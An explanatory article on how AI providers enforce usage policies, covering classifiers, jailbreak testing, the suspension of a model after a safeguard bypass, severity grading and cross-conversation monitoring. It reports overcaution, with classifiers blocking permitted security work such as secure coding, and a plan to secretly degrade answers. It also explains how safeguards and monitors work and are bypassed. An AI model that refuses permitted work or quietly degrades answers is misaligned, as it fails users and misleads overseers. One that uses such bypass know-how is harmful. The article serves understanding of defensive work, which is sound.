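# How AI Companies Enforce Usage Policies That Forbid Malicious Purposes

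## What the policies forbid and what the companies can see

A usage policy, which some companies call an acceptable use policy, is a company's published rules on what people may do with its AI models. The policies of Anthropic (which makes Claude), OpenAI (ChatGPT), and Google (Gemini) all forbid fraud, attacks on other people's computer systems, and tracking people without their consent. To enforce rules like these, a company has to work out a user's purpose, often from requests that look like ordinary office work, such as translating an article, fixing a script, or finding out who works at an institute.

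Anthropic's *Usage Policy* covers people who use its apps, developers who build on its API (the interface through which other software sends requests to a model), customers who reach Claude through a cloud company, and the end users of whatever those customers build. Anthropic's *Commercial Terms* also require businesses by contract to follow the policy. The current version took effect on November 12, 2026, according to ConductAtlas' analysis, *Anthropic API Usage Policy*.

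Until October 2022, developers had to wait for OpenAI to approve their applications, according to the changelog in OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026). About two weeks after dropping that wait, the company stopped requiring developers to register their applications and turned to "a combination of automated and manual methods" to catch violations. Most of the difficulty of enforcement follows from that choice, because a company that admits nearly everyone has to detect misuse afterwards. The newest version, in force since November 20, 2026, partly restores prior approval, requiring it for national security, intelligence and law enforcement uses, and for services that give third parties direct access to the models.

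### Three kinds of rule

Suppose a user wants a program that scans a network for weaknesses by contacting each machine and listing those with outdated or badly configured software. A hospital's security staff lawfully run such scans as routine maintenance. An intruder could use exactly the same program on the same hospital to prepare a crime, and in many places the scan itself would be a crime.

Some rules forbid particular outputs. OpenAI and Anthropic ban sexual material involving children no matter who wants it or why, and a reviewer can settle most cases by looking at the material. No such rule covers a network scanner, which is legitimate software.

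Purpose-based rules forbid an aim, such as fraud or breaking into a system. They allow the hospital's request and forbid the intruder's, but a company may not be able to tell the two apart from the text alone, because the text doesn't establish who owns the network or whether the owner gave permission.

The last group of rules limits who may use the service and from where. Anthropic keeps a list of supported countries, and *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* extends the limit to any organisation more than half owned by companies from unsupported regions, such as China, wherever it operates. The usage policy also bars people from returning after a ban and from reselling access without permission. A company can enforce these rules without reading conversations if it knows who its customers are. The rules also apply to people with no malicious purpose. Someone in an unsupported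 country breaks Anthropic's rules just by being a customer, even if they only use the service to scan their own office network.

Anthropic's *Transparency Hub* (2026) reports 11.4 million banned accounts for January to June 2026. It lists breaches of the usage policy, the terms of service and the regional rules as grounds for action but doesn't break down the total, so readers can't tell how many of those users had a malicious purpose.

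A company can sometimes avoid judging purpose by forbidding a whole activity. Anthropic does roughly this with weapons. Its policy forbids designing or testing them, with no exemption for lawful manufacturers, though they may use Claude for other work and some government customers can negotiate different terms. This makes the rule easier to apply but turns away legitimate customers. A similar ban on network scanning would hurt legitimate users much more, since defenders need scanning tools every day.

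### How the policies word a forbidden purpose

Anthropic's policy on computer security is based on permission. It forbids finding or exploiting weaknesses "without authorization of the system owner", and exempts work on systems the user owns or operates, work the owner has approved, and work within an authorised bug bounty, a scheme in which an organisation pays outsiders to report flaws. Anthropic's *Usage Policy Update* (2025) announced a dedicated section on computer and network compromise, citing the growing ability of the company's models to act as agents, which carry out multi-step work on their own. The permission test is fairly clear on paper but hard to apply, because the proof is usually a contract or an email that the model has never seen, and a user who lacks permission can claim to have it.

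OpenAI's policy is less detailed. It bans damaging or breaking into other people's systems. The ban includes "malicious or abusive cyber activity", but the policy doesn't define "malicious". That leaves the company more room for judgement and gives users less guidance about what is forbidden.

Google's *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* (2024) mostly describes content. Users may not generate or distribute content that "facilitates" phishing, malware or disruption of other people's infrastructure. Purpose still matters under this rule, because whether a scanner facilitates an attack depends on who runs it. Purpose is explicit in the section on misleading activities, where four of the five items end with "in order to deceive". Google also reserves the right to make exceptions where "harms are outweighed by substantial benefits to the public".

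All three policies allow the hospital's scan and forbid the intruder's, although both users might have typed the same request. Surveillance raises the same problem. Anthropic forbids compiling dossiers on people "in order to harass, intimidate, surveil, or cause harm", but it allows journalism, as well as fraud checks on account holders who have agreed to them. A reporter and a secret police officer could both start by asking for all public information about a named official.

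### What a provider can see

The evidence available for judging purpose is richer than a single prompt. Anthropic's *Privacy Policy* lists most of the categories, and other large providers hold much the same:

- Prompts and answers, including any reason the user gives for wanting the scanner.
- Tool calls, which are the commands a model issues when it works as an agent, for instance to run a program or open a web page. If the model runs the scan itself, the addresses of the target and the results normally pass through the conversation. If it only writes the script, they may never appear.
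- Payment details, and the name, email address and phone number on the account.
- The network address of the user's device, which gives a rough location, along with the type of device and the times of use.
- The account's history, such as earlier conversations still in storage and earlier warnings.

Anthropic added biometric identity checks for consumer accounts to its privacy policy, effective July 8, 2026, according to PPC Land's *Anthropic's new privacy policy adds biometric checks to Claude accounts*.

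By default, no Anthropic employee can read the business data that the company keeps from its most capable models, so software does nearly all of the reviewing. According to Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* (2026), a small group of approved reviewers can still open a conversation through a controlled route, for example after an automated system has flagged it, and a log that they cannot alter records each access.

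Providers can't see much of what users do outside their services. Once the user copies the scanner out of the conversation, the provider doesn't learn whether anyone ran it, or against whom. It also can't see what the same person does with a competitor's model. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) notes that malicious users combine AI with websites and social media accounts, and sometimes use different AI models at different points in their work. Anyone can also download an open-weight model and run it on their own machine, in which case the model's maker has no account to ban and no logs of the use.

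### Zero data retention

Providers can also see less of what some customers do because of zero data retention, an arrangement under which the provider does not keep a customer's prompts and answers. According to OpenAI's *Your data*, OpenAI ordinarily stores logs of API use for up to 30 days to check for abuse, but customers it approves can have their content left out. Those customers are then responsible for making sure their own users follow the rules.

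For zero-retention customers, automated checks still run on each exchange as it happens. Anthropic keeps the results of those checks and reserves the right to store content when required by law or needed to combat misuse. OpenAI keeps images that its systems flag as possible child abuse material. But providers can't later review exchanges they haven't stored. A provider can check a request for a network scanner when it arrives, for example, but can't later compare it with forty other requests from the same customer and notice that each one named a different hospital.

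From June 9, 2026, Anthropic required 30 days of data retention for its most capable models, the "Mythos-class", on every platform that offers them. Anthropic argued that classifiers can detect espionage and extortion campaigns only by comparing many requests. Many customers, especially in regulated industries, found the requirement hard to accept. On August 19, OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) previewed an alternative called Private Safety Processing, and Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) compared the two approaches. In OpenAI's system, the content stays in storage that the customer controls, or on OpenAI's servers under encryption keys that only the customer holds. Software looks for patterns across related conversations, and OpenAI's staff learn the category and severity of an alert but never see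 the text.

Anthropic moved in the same direction in September. Its *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes a design in which monitoring data can be stored in the customer's own cloud account. Until the system was ready, Anthropic gave eligible customers zero retention on two of the models concerned, Claude Fable 5 and 5.1.

The two designs differ in who acts on an alert. OpenAI can use its signal to decide whether enforcement is necessary, while Anthropic's scheme sends flags to the customer for its own staff to review. If a bank employee runs an odd-looking scan, the bank is the better judge because it knows whether its security team ordered one. It is also better placed to recognize a thief using its stolen credentials. The arrangement looks weaker when the customer is the wrongdoer, so it depends heavily on how carefully Anthropic chooses eligible customers.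 As a fallback, OpenAI can give a customer written notice, withdraw zero retention for that customer on particular models, and let staff read flagged content when it needs to investigate or prevent severe harm.

### Four measures of how well detection works

Suppose 100,000 people ask for a network scanner in one month, and 100 of them are intruders. The base rate, which is the share of users or requests that are malicious before anyone considers the evidence, is then 0.1%. These numbers are invented, but a base rate this low causes problems for enforcement.

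A classifier, an automated system that labels requests or conversations as allowed or suspect, now checks all 100,000 users. It catches 90 of the 100 intruders, so its detection rate, or recall (the share of real misuse it catches), is 90%. It also flags 999 of the 99,900 legitimate users, so its false positive rate (the share of legitimate activity it wrongly flags) is 1%.

Both figures sound respectable. But the classifier has flagged 1,089 people in all, and only 90 of them are intruders. Precision, the share of flagged cases that are real misuse, is about 8%. With *b* for the base rate, *d* for the detection rate and *f* for the false positive rate:

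precision = *d* × *b* / (*d* × *b* + *f* × (1 − *b*))

Catching every intruder would raise precision only to about 9%, while cutting the false positive rate to 0.1% would raise it to about 47%. When misuse is rare, most flags fall on legitimate users because they far outnumber intruders. A company that banned everyone flagged in the first example would ban eleven legitimate users for each intruder.

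Precision is also easier to check than the detection rate, since reviewers can go through a sample of flagged cases and count the correct ones. Calculating the detection rate requires knowing how many intruders the system missed, and a provider has no list of those.

### From refusal to disclosure

Enforcement runs in a rough order. The model may first refuse a request because its maker has trained it to. Classifiers monitor the exchange as it happens, and when one fires, the company can steer the answer with added instructions or stop it, as Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) describes. Anthropic's usage policy states explicitly that such a block does not mean the user has been found to have broken the rules. After the model has answered, the company can analyze stored conversations, which is called offline monitoring and can reveal a pattern that no single exchange contains.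 Investigators take up the serious cases. According to Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence*, they establish what the user was doing, name who is behind it where the evidence allows, ban the accounts, improve the safeguards, and share what they have learned with governments, partners and the public. Less serious cases end sooner. Google's *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy*, a help page on enforcement, describes notifying the user first and imposing restrictions for repeated violations.

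Regular public disclosure began on February 14, 2024, when OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI by state-affiliated threat actors* (2024) announced that the company had closed accounts tied to five groups linked to China, Iran, North Korea and Russia. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) reports that the company had disrupted more than 40 networks by October 2025. The five groups had mostly wanted translations, public information, help with coding errors and simple scripts. The leads came from outside the conversations. Microsoft's *Staying ahead of threat actors in the age of AI* (2024) explains that the company's analysts collected activity from infrastructure they already associated with known attackers, then passed it to OpenAI. In terms of the scanner example, the investigators started from a small pool with a very high base rate, so even a request for a translation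 was worth checking.

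## Sorting requests and blocking them as they arrive

Those first investigations began with a tip about known attackers. For almost every other user, a provider has to decide within seconds, while the model is answering, with little information beyond the exchange itself. Software can't verify in that time whether a hospital ordered a scan. Automated systems therefore mostly assess the activity rather than the person's purpose, and the company decides in advance which activities it will support for a user it knows nothing about.

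### Four categories for cyber requests

Anthropic described its scheme for cybersecurity after it relaunched Claude Fable 5, then its most capable public model, in July 2026. The company trains its classifiers to tell four categories apart:

| Category | Sample requests | Intended treatment on Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Writing ransomware; tampering with logs to hide an intrusion; sabotaging a water or power system | Block all |
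| High-risk dual use | Running a penetration test (a mock attack that the owner has ordered); developing an exploit (code that takes advantage of a flaw) | Block until Anthropic can limit access to users it knows to be legitimate |
| Low-risk dual use | Scanning publicly accessible systems; finding flaws that other models or tools can already find | Allow many, but block a large fraction as a precaution |
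| Benign | Debugging; installing patches; analysing logs after an incident | Allow; any block is probably a mistake |

Anthropic sets the categories by comparing how useful an activity is to attackers and to defenders. Defenders have little use for ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays, and patches are of little help to attackers. Anthropic also weighs how much damage an activity can do. It prohibits some techniques that it acknowledges security teams regularly use, such as evading antivirus software, because these techniques are so harmful and so common in real attacks.

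The high-risk group is difficult to handle because penetration testers deliberately do what intruders do. Anthropic writes that the difference lies in "who is doing the work, and under what authorization". This is the permission test from its usage policy, and a classifier can't apply it by reading a conversation, so Anthropic chose to block the whole group for everyone. The classifiers are therefore stricter than the policy, and a tester with a signed contract can't do this work on Fable 5 even though it breaks no rule.

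The network scanner from the earlier example probably belongs in the low-risk group, since ordinary tools already do the same job, though a cautious classifier might still block the hospital staff's request for it. If the staff then asked the model to break into one of the weak machines to prove that the weakness was real, that request would be high-risk dual use. The classifier should block it whether it came from the hospital or from the intruder.

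Anthropic sorts requests to find software flaws into two groups, depending on whether other widely available models could find the same flaw. If they could, blocking Fable protects nobody and takes away a defender's chance to fix the flaw. If only Fable could, answering would give an attacker something that no other public model offers. The reasoning is sensible, but the distinction is hard to apply because nobody knows how difficult a flaw is to find until someone has found it. The same request can also change groups when a competitor releases a better model.

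Other purposes need their own categories. Anthropic treats fraud without malware as a separate topic, so this scheme prohibits an email that tricks an employee into opening malware but does not cover one that persuades the employee to make a bank transfer.

### The model's own refusal

Models are trained to refuse harmful requests, and this refusal acts before any classifier does. Anthropic measured it on Mythos 5, which is the same underlying model as Fable 5 but has fewer safeguards and is available only to vetted partners. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) reports that testers sent Mythos 5 harmful requests in 16 policy areas and seven languages, and 97.09% of its answers did not help with the harm. It refused only 0.03% of sensitive but legitimate requests.

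Fable 5, with its classifiers switched on, scored 96.94% on the harmful requests, which is no better. This is probably because the new classifiers cover only a few subjects, mostly cybersecurity, biology and chemistry. Across the rest of the usage policy, trained refusal is the main safeguard against a single bad request.

A plain request is an easy test, though. People who want forbidden help often use a jailbreak, a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, refused 91.5% of requests in a set of cyber jailbreak tests, against 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The gain is real, but its size is hard to interpret. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) explains that other AI models write the prompts for OpenAI's fixed jailbreak tests to defeat earlier GPT models, so low scores for the older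 models are expected. Half of the prompts came from an attacking model that OpenAI had kept out of Astra's training, so Astra is less likely to have merely learned to recognise one attacker's style.

A model that resists 91.5% of attacks is still vulnerable to someone who keeps trying. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, there would be about a 59% chance that at least one of ten succeeded. Real attempts aren't independent, but the calculation shows why OpenAI also runs a harsher test, in which an attacking model adapts over several turns and Astra passes only if it withstands every attempt. Both tests leave out the classifiers that OpenAI runs in production, so they cover only one layer of its defences.

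### Classifiers on requests and answers

A classifier needs thousands of labelled examples, and a company has few real conversations in which someone plans a chemical attack. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, set out Anthropic's way around the shortage:

1. Staff write a "constitution", a list in ordinary language of what the classifier should allow and what it should block. Explaining high-school chemistry is on the list of permitted subjects, for example, and producing restricted chemicals on a larger scale is on the other list.
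2. A language model without the usual refusal training writes requests and answers that fit each entry.
3. Software multiplies these examples by translating them, rewording them and disguising them in the style of known jailbreaks.
4. Engineers train the classifiers on the result, together with a large stock of harmless requests.

When the rules change, the company edits the list and generates new examples. It doesn't have to wait for misuse to occur.

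The 2025 system had two classifiers. One checked the user's prompt, and the other checked the answer as the model generated it. After every token (a word or part of a word), the second classifier estimated how likely the complete answer was to be harmful, and the system cut the answer off once the estimate passed a set threshold. Users could therefore still watch an answer appear word by word instead of waiting for a check at the end.

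In automated tests, the model refused more than 95% of jailbreak attempts with the classifiers, compared with 14% without them. The engineers had held these kinds of jailbreaks back from training. The classifiers also raised the refusal rate on real traffic by 0.38 percentage points and increased the computing needed to run the model by 23.7%.

Sharma and colleagues also paid outsiders to attack a classifier-guarded model in search of a universal jailbreak, one that works on nearly every forbidden question in a subject. Nobody found one in an estimated 3,000 hours or more, but the system they attacked was an earlier prototype that refused far more legitimate requests than the later version. One report initially looked like a success, but it turned out to result from a programming error that let the model keep writing for up to 128 tokens after the classifier flagged the answer.

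A year later, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) described the successor system in *Constitutional Classifiers++*. They found that attackers could get past the older pair of classifiers because some answers look harmless without the prompt. They tried a single classifier that reads the prompt and answer together. It resisted attacks better but cost 50% more to run, so they looked for ways to use it less often.

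Their solution was to put a cheap check in front. While a model processes text, it produces long lists of internal numbers called activations. A probe multiplies these by weights learned in training and adds them up:

score = *w* · *a* + *b*

where *a* stands for the activations, *w* for the weights and *b* for a constant. The probe costs almost nothing, because the model has to compute the activations anyway. If the score is high enough, the system passes the exchange to a full classifier, and the final score is a weighted average, 55% from the probe and 45% from the classifier. The probe can afford to be jumpy, since a false alarm at this stage leads only to a second look. In a month-long trial on live traffic it passed on about 5.5% of the traffic, and the complete system flagged 0.05% of requests.

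Cunningham and colleagues compared four designs for blocking requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A serious jailbreak here means an attack that got substantial answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions.

| Design | Computing cost (older pair = 100) | Serious jailbreaks per 100,000 attempts | Share of live traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for prompt and answer | 100 | 1.87 | 0.073% |
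| One classifier reading both together | 150 | 0.89 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8 | 0.88 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then a classifier | 3.5 | 0.51 | 0.050% |

The cost saving is the best supported of these results. The paper also reports a fall in the refusal rate from 0.38% in 2025 to 0.05%, but the rate was already only 0.073% in its own version of the older pair, and two of the other designs refused less than the final one. The evidence that the final system resists jailbreaks better is weak. Testers made about 198,000 attempts on it and found one serious jailbreak. At the previous design's rate they would have found one or two, so the difference could easily be luck. Experts working outside the paid programme found universal jailbreaks for that previous design, using automated tools and a lot of effort.

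OpenAI also checks conversations in two tiers. According to Cunningham and colleagues, the first tier only identifies conversations about dangerous subjects, such as biology, and a stronger system then examines those conversations. Anthropic's probe, by contrast, checks for signs of harm from the start.

Fable 5's cyber classifiers also use a probe followed by a classifier. Anthropic trained them on harmful exchanges and gave extra weight to long tasks in which the model works as an agent, because it expected widespread abuse to take that form. On a benchmark in which models try to build exploits for flaws in the Chrome browser, the safeguards flagged 407 of 410 runs (99.3%), after an average of 27 turns. Nobody was trying to evade them, so that rate is close to a best case. A testing company, 10a Labs, also reported that the classifiers reacted to the overall pattern of an operation once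 enough pieces had appeared. An intruder might therefore get some work done before the classifiers react.

### Blocking, warning or rerouting

When a classifier flags a request, the company has to choose what the user gets. The bluntest option is to stop the answer. For its most capable models, Anthropic usually prefers to reroute the request to a weaker model. Requests that set off Fable 5's classifiers initially went to Claude Opus 4.8, and Anthropic promised to tell users each time. It reasoned that an answer from a good but weaker model is much better for a legitimate user than a refusal.

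On a test built around flaws in the Firefox browser, Mythos 5 produced a working exploit in 88.4% of attempts, and Opus 4.8 did so in 8.8%. The gap is wide, but Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) overstated it by reporting that Opus 4.8 lacked the reasoning ability to complete the high-risk requests. Rerouting those requests to Opus 4.8 withholds the stronger model's extra ability, which limits the harm that a new release adds. It doesn't keep an intruder from using Opus 4.8, whose own safeguards are looser, so the older problem of malicious purpose remains.

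Earlier in 2026, OpenAI had used automated monitors to reroute suspicious traffic from GPT-5.3-Codex to the less capable GPT-5.2, according to *Cyber Safety*, a help page for its coding tool Codex. At first the checks mostly applied to whole accounts, and people could regain access to GPT-5.3-Codex by verifying their identity. OpenAI planned to check individual requests instead in most cases, which would keep one odd-looking task from moving all of a person's work to the weaker model. When the page was published, only a test version of the command-line tool notified users of a switch, though request logs also showed which model had answered.

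When Fable 5 launched, Anthropic planned to make its answers to a narrow set of requests about developing frontier AI models less useful without telling users. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, called this a serious mistake and reported that the company reversed it within 48 hours, after a fierce reaction. Anthropic replaced the hidden measures with visible rerouting. Hidden safeguards make it harder for attackers to work out which wording triggered them. But legitimate users who don't know that a safeguard has acted can't report a false positive, and they may trust a poor answer or waste days looking for a bug that the provider introduced on purpose.

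### The threshold and the safety margin

A classifier produces a score, and someone has to decide how high it must be before the system acts. In the invented month from the previous section, the classifier caught 90 of 100 intruders and wrongly flagged 999 legitimate users. Suppose the company lowers the threshold, and the same classifier catches 98 intruders but flags 4,995 legitimate users. The lower threshold catches eight more intruders but stops almost 4,000 more legitimate users, or about 500 for each additional intruder.

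Whether it is worth blocking legitimate requests to stop dangerous ones depends on what an intruder could do with the answer. It would make no sense for a simple scanner, which anyone can download, but it might be worthwhile for help that could bring down a power grid. Anthropic's safety margin deliberately blocks legitimate or low-risk requests so that fewer dangerous ones get through. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that under this approach a request has to look very clearly safe to pass, and that the company made the margin for Fable 5 much larger than for any earlier launch.

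The margin also limits the harm from jailbreaks. Many jailbreaks weaken a safeguard only slightly, so a request just over the line gets through, but anything clearly harmful still triggers the classifier. If the provider has drawn the line among low-risk requests, these jailbreaks expose only low-risk help. This is a good argument for a margin, but it makes a safeguard's success harder to define. A provider can describe almost any reported bypass as a harmless intrusion into the margin, and outsiders can't confirm this without seeing what the model produced.

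A provider can vary its threshold by user, loosening the limits for those whose identity and work it has checked and tightening them for others. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), for example, describes training GPT-6 Astra to refuse a broader range of dual-use requests from users the company has flagged as potentially high-risk.

Moving the threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other, while a better classifier can reduce both. In August 2026, after rewriting the rules for Fable 5's biology classifier and retraining it, Anthropic reported about 85% fewer biology-related reroutings. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) attributes the drop to describing harmless uses in much more detail, which helped the classifier separate everyday health questions from sensitive research. Anthropic checked that the new version still generally reacted to harmful requests, but it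 didn't publish detection rates from before and after the change, so readers can't tell how much of the drop came from better sorting and how much from a looser threshold.

### The suspension and return of Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 on June 9, 2026. In the month before, it moved staff from other teams to double the number of people working on the cyber safeguards, and invited outsiders to attack those safeguards.

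In an internal test, an automated attacker got Fable 5 to complete 5% of a set of short offensive tasks, compared with 57% for Opus 4.8. A public contest targeted Opus 4.8 fitted with similar classifiers, because Anthropic reserved Fable 5 for a smaller private contest. The public contest drew about 100,000 attempts and produced no universal jailbreak, only two jailbreaks that each worked on a single, simpler task. But the contestants had no API access, which ruled out heavy automation, and they couldn't go back a step after a block.

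The exception was the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, which tested the final launch version by hand and with automated tools. Within a few hours, its testers found a jailbreak that worked on single questions about finding and exploiting flaws. About two days later, they could sometimes get the model to carry out several steps of an attack, though not reliably a complete one. The institute warned against using those times to measure the strength of the safeguards, since it was still adapting its methods. Even so, the finding fits Anthropic's stated aim of making jailbreaks slow and costly enough to detect before anyone used them widely. In SC Media's *‘Mythos-level’ Fable model released to public*, Etay Maor of the security company Cato Networks said that such protections slow attackers down rather than stop them.

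Legitimate users noticed the safeguards at once. Valentina Palmiotti, who leads offensive security research at IBM's X-Force, wrote that Fable "rejects any request that could be tangentially cyber related", including a request to read a blog post. Matt Suiche, another security veteran, said that even asking for secure code triggered a block. Anthropic included secure coding in a list of benign uses it published a few weeks later, so this block was an error by the company's own standard.

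Anthropic had admitted in advance that the safeguards were stricter than ideal, and reported that they fired in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. The Hacker News (2026) pointed out that this figure counts every rerouting, justified or not. It is therefore an upper limit on the share of sessions wrongly interrupted, not a false positive rate. The average also includes people who use Fable to edit novels or plan holidays, so the rate was presumably far higher for someone who works on security all day. It also covers biology and chemistry, where Fable at first rerouted most requests.

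In the same post, Mowshowitz defended the tradeoff. He argued that Anthropic was never going to release Mythos to the public without safeguards, so the realistic alternative to being sent to Opus in 5% of sessions was using Opus in all of them. This is a persuasive argument for releasing the model, since even a security researcher could still use Opus 4.8 and was no worse off than the week before. It doesn't justify tolerating errors such as the secure-code block, and Mowshowitz also wanted Anthropic to reduce them.

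The model became unavailable three days after the launch. Amazon researchers had reported a way to bypass the safeguards, and after learning of the report, the US government placed export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on June 12. The order barred access for foreign nationals, both in the United States and abroad. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality on the spot, so it suspended both models for everyone.

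The Amazon researchers had used the bypass to make Fable identify a number of software flaws and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic reviewed the report with Amazon and the government and concluded that the danger was small. Several weaker models, including some from competitors, found the same flaws, and every model Anthropic tested could produce the same demonstration. Anthropic called the episode a borderline case involving only routine defensive work.

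That description fits the search for flaws better than it fits the demonstration. Anthropic's later list puts exploit development under high-risk dual use, which Fable's classifiers should block. So the safeguard did fail, even if the failure gave attackers nothing they couldn't get elsewhere. The two sides could read the same report and disagree about how serious it was because one could ask whether the block had held and the other what an attacker had gained.

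The government lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day, 19 days after the suspension. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* reported that Mythos 5 had already gone back to a set of US organisations that run and defend critical infrastructure. Fable 5 came back with a new classifier that Anthropic had trained to recognise the behaviour in the Amazon report. The classifier blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. Anthropic added that in a very small share of cases the model may still give some information, but too little to help an attacker.

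The 99% is the detection rate for one known technique, measured after the company had trained a classifier to stop it. It shows that the repair worked, but not how well the classifier would detect a technique that nobody had reported yet, or what share of all attempted cyber misuse Fable blocks. A figure like the 95% in the 2025 paper is more informative about unreported techniques, because those jailbreaks were new to the classifier. The company didn't publish the number of trials or say how much the test prompts varied. Researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US government's AI testing body, examined the old and new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, agreed that both were extraordinarily strong.

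Anthropic acknowledged that the fix, a new classifier, flagged more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging, but it did not say how many more. A government order had been based on a single missed case, and there was no comparable pressure on behalf of the programmers who would now be interrupted more often. In those circumstances, a company will tend to accept more false alarms to avoid another miss.

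Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reports that Fable 5.1 became generally available at the start of September. Because the model was more capable at cyber tasks, Anthropic kept a wide safety margin, but it reported fewer false positives than at Fable 5's launch. The safeguards still fired more readily than those on its less capable Opus 5. By October, Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* listed secure code review and finding flaws in one's own source code among the things any user could do. It also warned that classifiers might interrupt malware analysis, although in the summer the company had counted taking malware apart to study it as benign.

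### Grading a jailbreak

The Fable 5 suspension made it obvious that companies and governments had no shared way of judging how bad a bypass was. Anthropic responded with a draft Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale, which it is developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It runs from CJS-0, which is merely informational, through low, medium and high to CJS-4, which is critical. Each step up should mean a problem several times more serious. Assessors score four things and add up the results:

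- Capability gain: how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools already available.
- Breadth: how many different targets or kinds of attack the same technique works on.
- Ease of weaponization: how little effort and skill it takes to turn the technique into a working attack.
- Discoverability: how easily an attacker could get hold of the technique.

If the capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the result is CJS-0, however broad or well known the technique is. Otherwise, the total score sets a minimum level, which assessors can raise but not lower. They can raise it if, for instance, the model has revealed a serious new flaw in widely used software.

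Anthropic illustrates the scale with Log4Shell, a severe flaw in common logging software that became public in December 2021. In its example, no other tool could find the flaw at that time, so a jailbreak that led a model to find it would have received a serious rating. The same jailbreak would rate CJS-0 today because every scanner detects the flaw.

According to Anthropic, weaker models could do everything that Fable had done in the Amazon report, so that bypass would presumably rate at or near zero too. The rating depends on the comparison with other models, and Anthropic ran that comparison itself while its main product was off the market. A government that relies on the scale would want someone else to repeat the test. As freely available models improve, the same bypass also gets a lower severity rating each year, even if the attack it helps with does just as much damage.

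For the most severe cases, such as a jailbreak that someone is already using to cripple a power grid or banking system, Anthropic has promised to start deploying countermeasures as soon as it confirms the severity. It is setting up a team to watch the main reporting channels around the clock, and it takes outside reports through a dedicated programme on HackerOne, a platform where researchers submit security flaws. OpenAI announced in September that it was also working with industry partners on a common rating system.

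## Finding misuse across many conversations

Safeguards that act while a model is answering mostly judge one exchange or task at a time, but some kinds of misuse can't be recognized from a single exchange. *Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization*, a February 2025 Anthropic post by Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues, gives the example of a user who asks Claude to click a button on a website. The user may be testing the site's design or running a click farm, which cheats advertisers by faking visits. One click isn't enough to tell which, but a thousand clicks on advertisements would suggest a click farm.

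Attacks on the safeguards can also be spread across many prompts. Anthropic mentions users who send hundreds of slight variations of one prompt in the hope that one gets through. A single variation may pass for a clumsy question, but the attack is hard to miss when a hundred are seen together.

Offline monitoring lets a company compare activity across weeks of conversations and bring in human reviewers, but by then the user already has the answer. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) points out that some harm is irreversible at that stage, because nobody can recall stolen data. Offline monitoring can therefore supplement blocking but not replace it.

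### Summarising what one account does

The first obstacle is volume. An exchange in which Claude operates a computer can run to hundreds of thousands of tokens, many of them from screenshots, and a heavy user produces a great many exchanges. Sumers and colleagues dealt with this by summarising twice:

1. A language model condenses each exchange into a few hundred tokens, recording what the user seemed to want and anything that happened in the real world as a result.
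2. Hundreds of these summaries now fit into one prompt. The model reads them together, usually for a single account, and writes a report on the types of use and the possible harms, citing the exchanges that support its conclusions.
3. The model assigns a level of harm, following definitions and examples from Anthropic's staff.
4. Human reviewers use these levels to decide what to read. If a report seems to describe a violation, they check the cited exchanges and a random sample of the others.

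The random sample matters because the model chose the citations, and it may have picked the few exchanges that fit a mistaken conclusion.

A summary preserves what the user was doing, so it can expose a click farm that adding up an ordinary classifier's scores would miss because every click scores close to zero. The model also has instructions to flag obvious harm that isn't on its list, such as the attempts to buy ingredients for explosives that it flagged in one case.

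Staff compared summaries of single exchanges with the originals and judged 96% of the summaries accurate enough for deciding whether the use was harmful, and 98% complete enough. The account reports are harder to grade because they contain more inference. Sumers and colleagues call them highly reliable but give no figure.

The method has some outside support. *Measuring Harmfulness of Computer-Using Agents* (2025) found that AI monitors did worse on computer tasks than on ordinary malicious prompts, probably because single actions carry so little context. Summarising in two stages improved detection, and the gain was larger with Claude 4 Sonnet as the monitor than with the older Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

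Apart from activity by known testers, the worst misuse the system found in its first months involved small amounts of advertising spam on online marketplaces. By August 2025, Anthropic was also using the method to look for harmful cyber activity.

### Grouping similar conversations with Clio

A report on one account is of little use if the operator has spread the work over many accounts. To find such patterns, a company has to compare accounts with one another. Anthropic's first published system for this was Clio, which Tamkin, McCain and colleagues described in December 2024.

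Clio first has a model write a short description of each conversation, such as its topic. Software converts each description into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for descriptions with similar meanings. The *k*-means algorithm then sorts the embeddings into *k* groups. It assigns each embedding to the nearest of *k* centres, moves each centre to the average of its group, and repeats until the groups stop changing. Another model reads a sample from each group and writes a title and summary for the group. Finally, Clio arranges the groups into a hierarchy that analysts can browse.

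Tamkin and colleagues tested Clio on 19,476 artificial conversations whose topics they knew. It identified the right category 94% of the time, compared with 5% for guessing. Running it on 100,000 conversations cost about $49, or a twentieth of a cent each.

When Anthropic uses Clio to research how people use Claude, the system discards groups with too few accounts and removes summaries that contain private information. For safety work, Anthropic switches off both protections, and a small number of authorised staff can trace a group back to the accounts in it.

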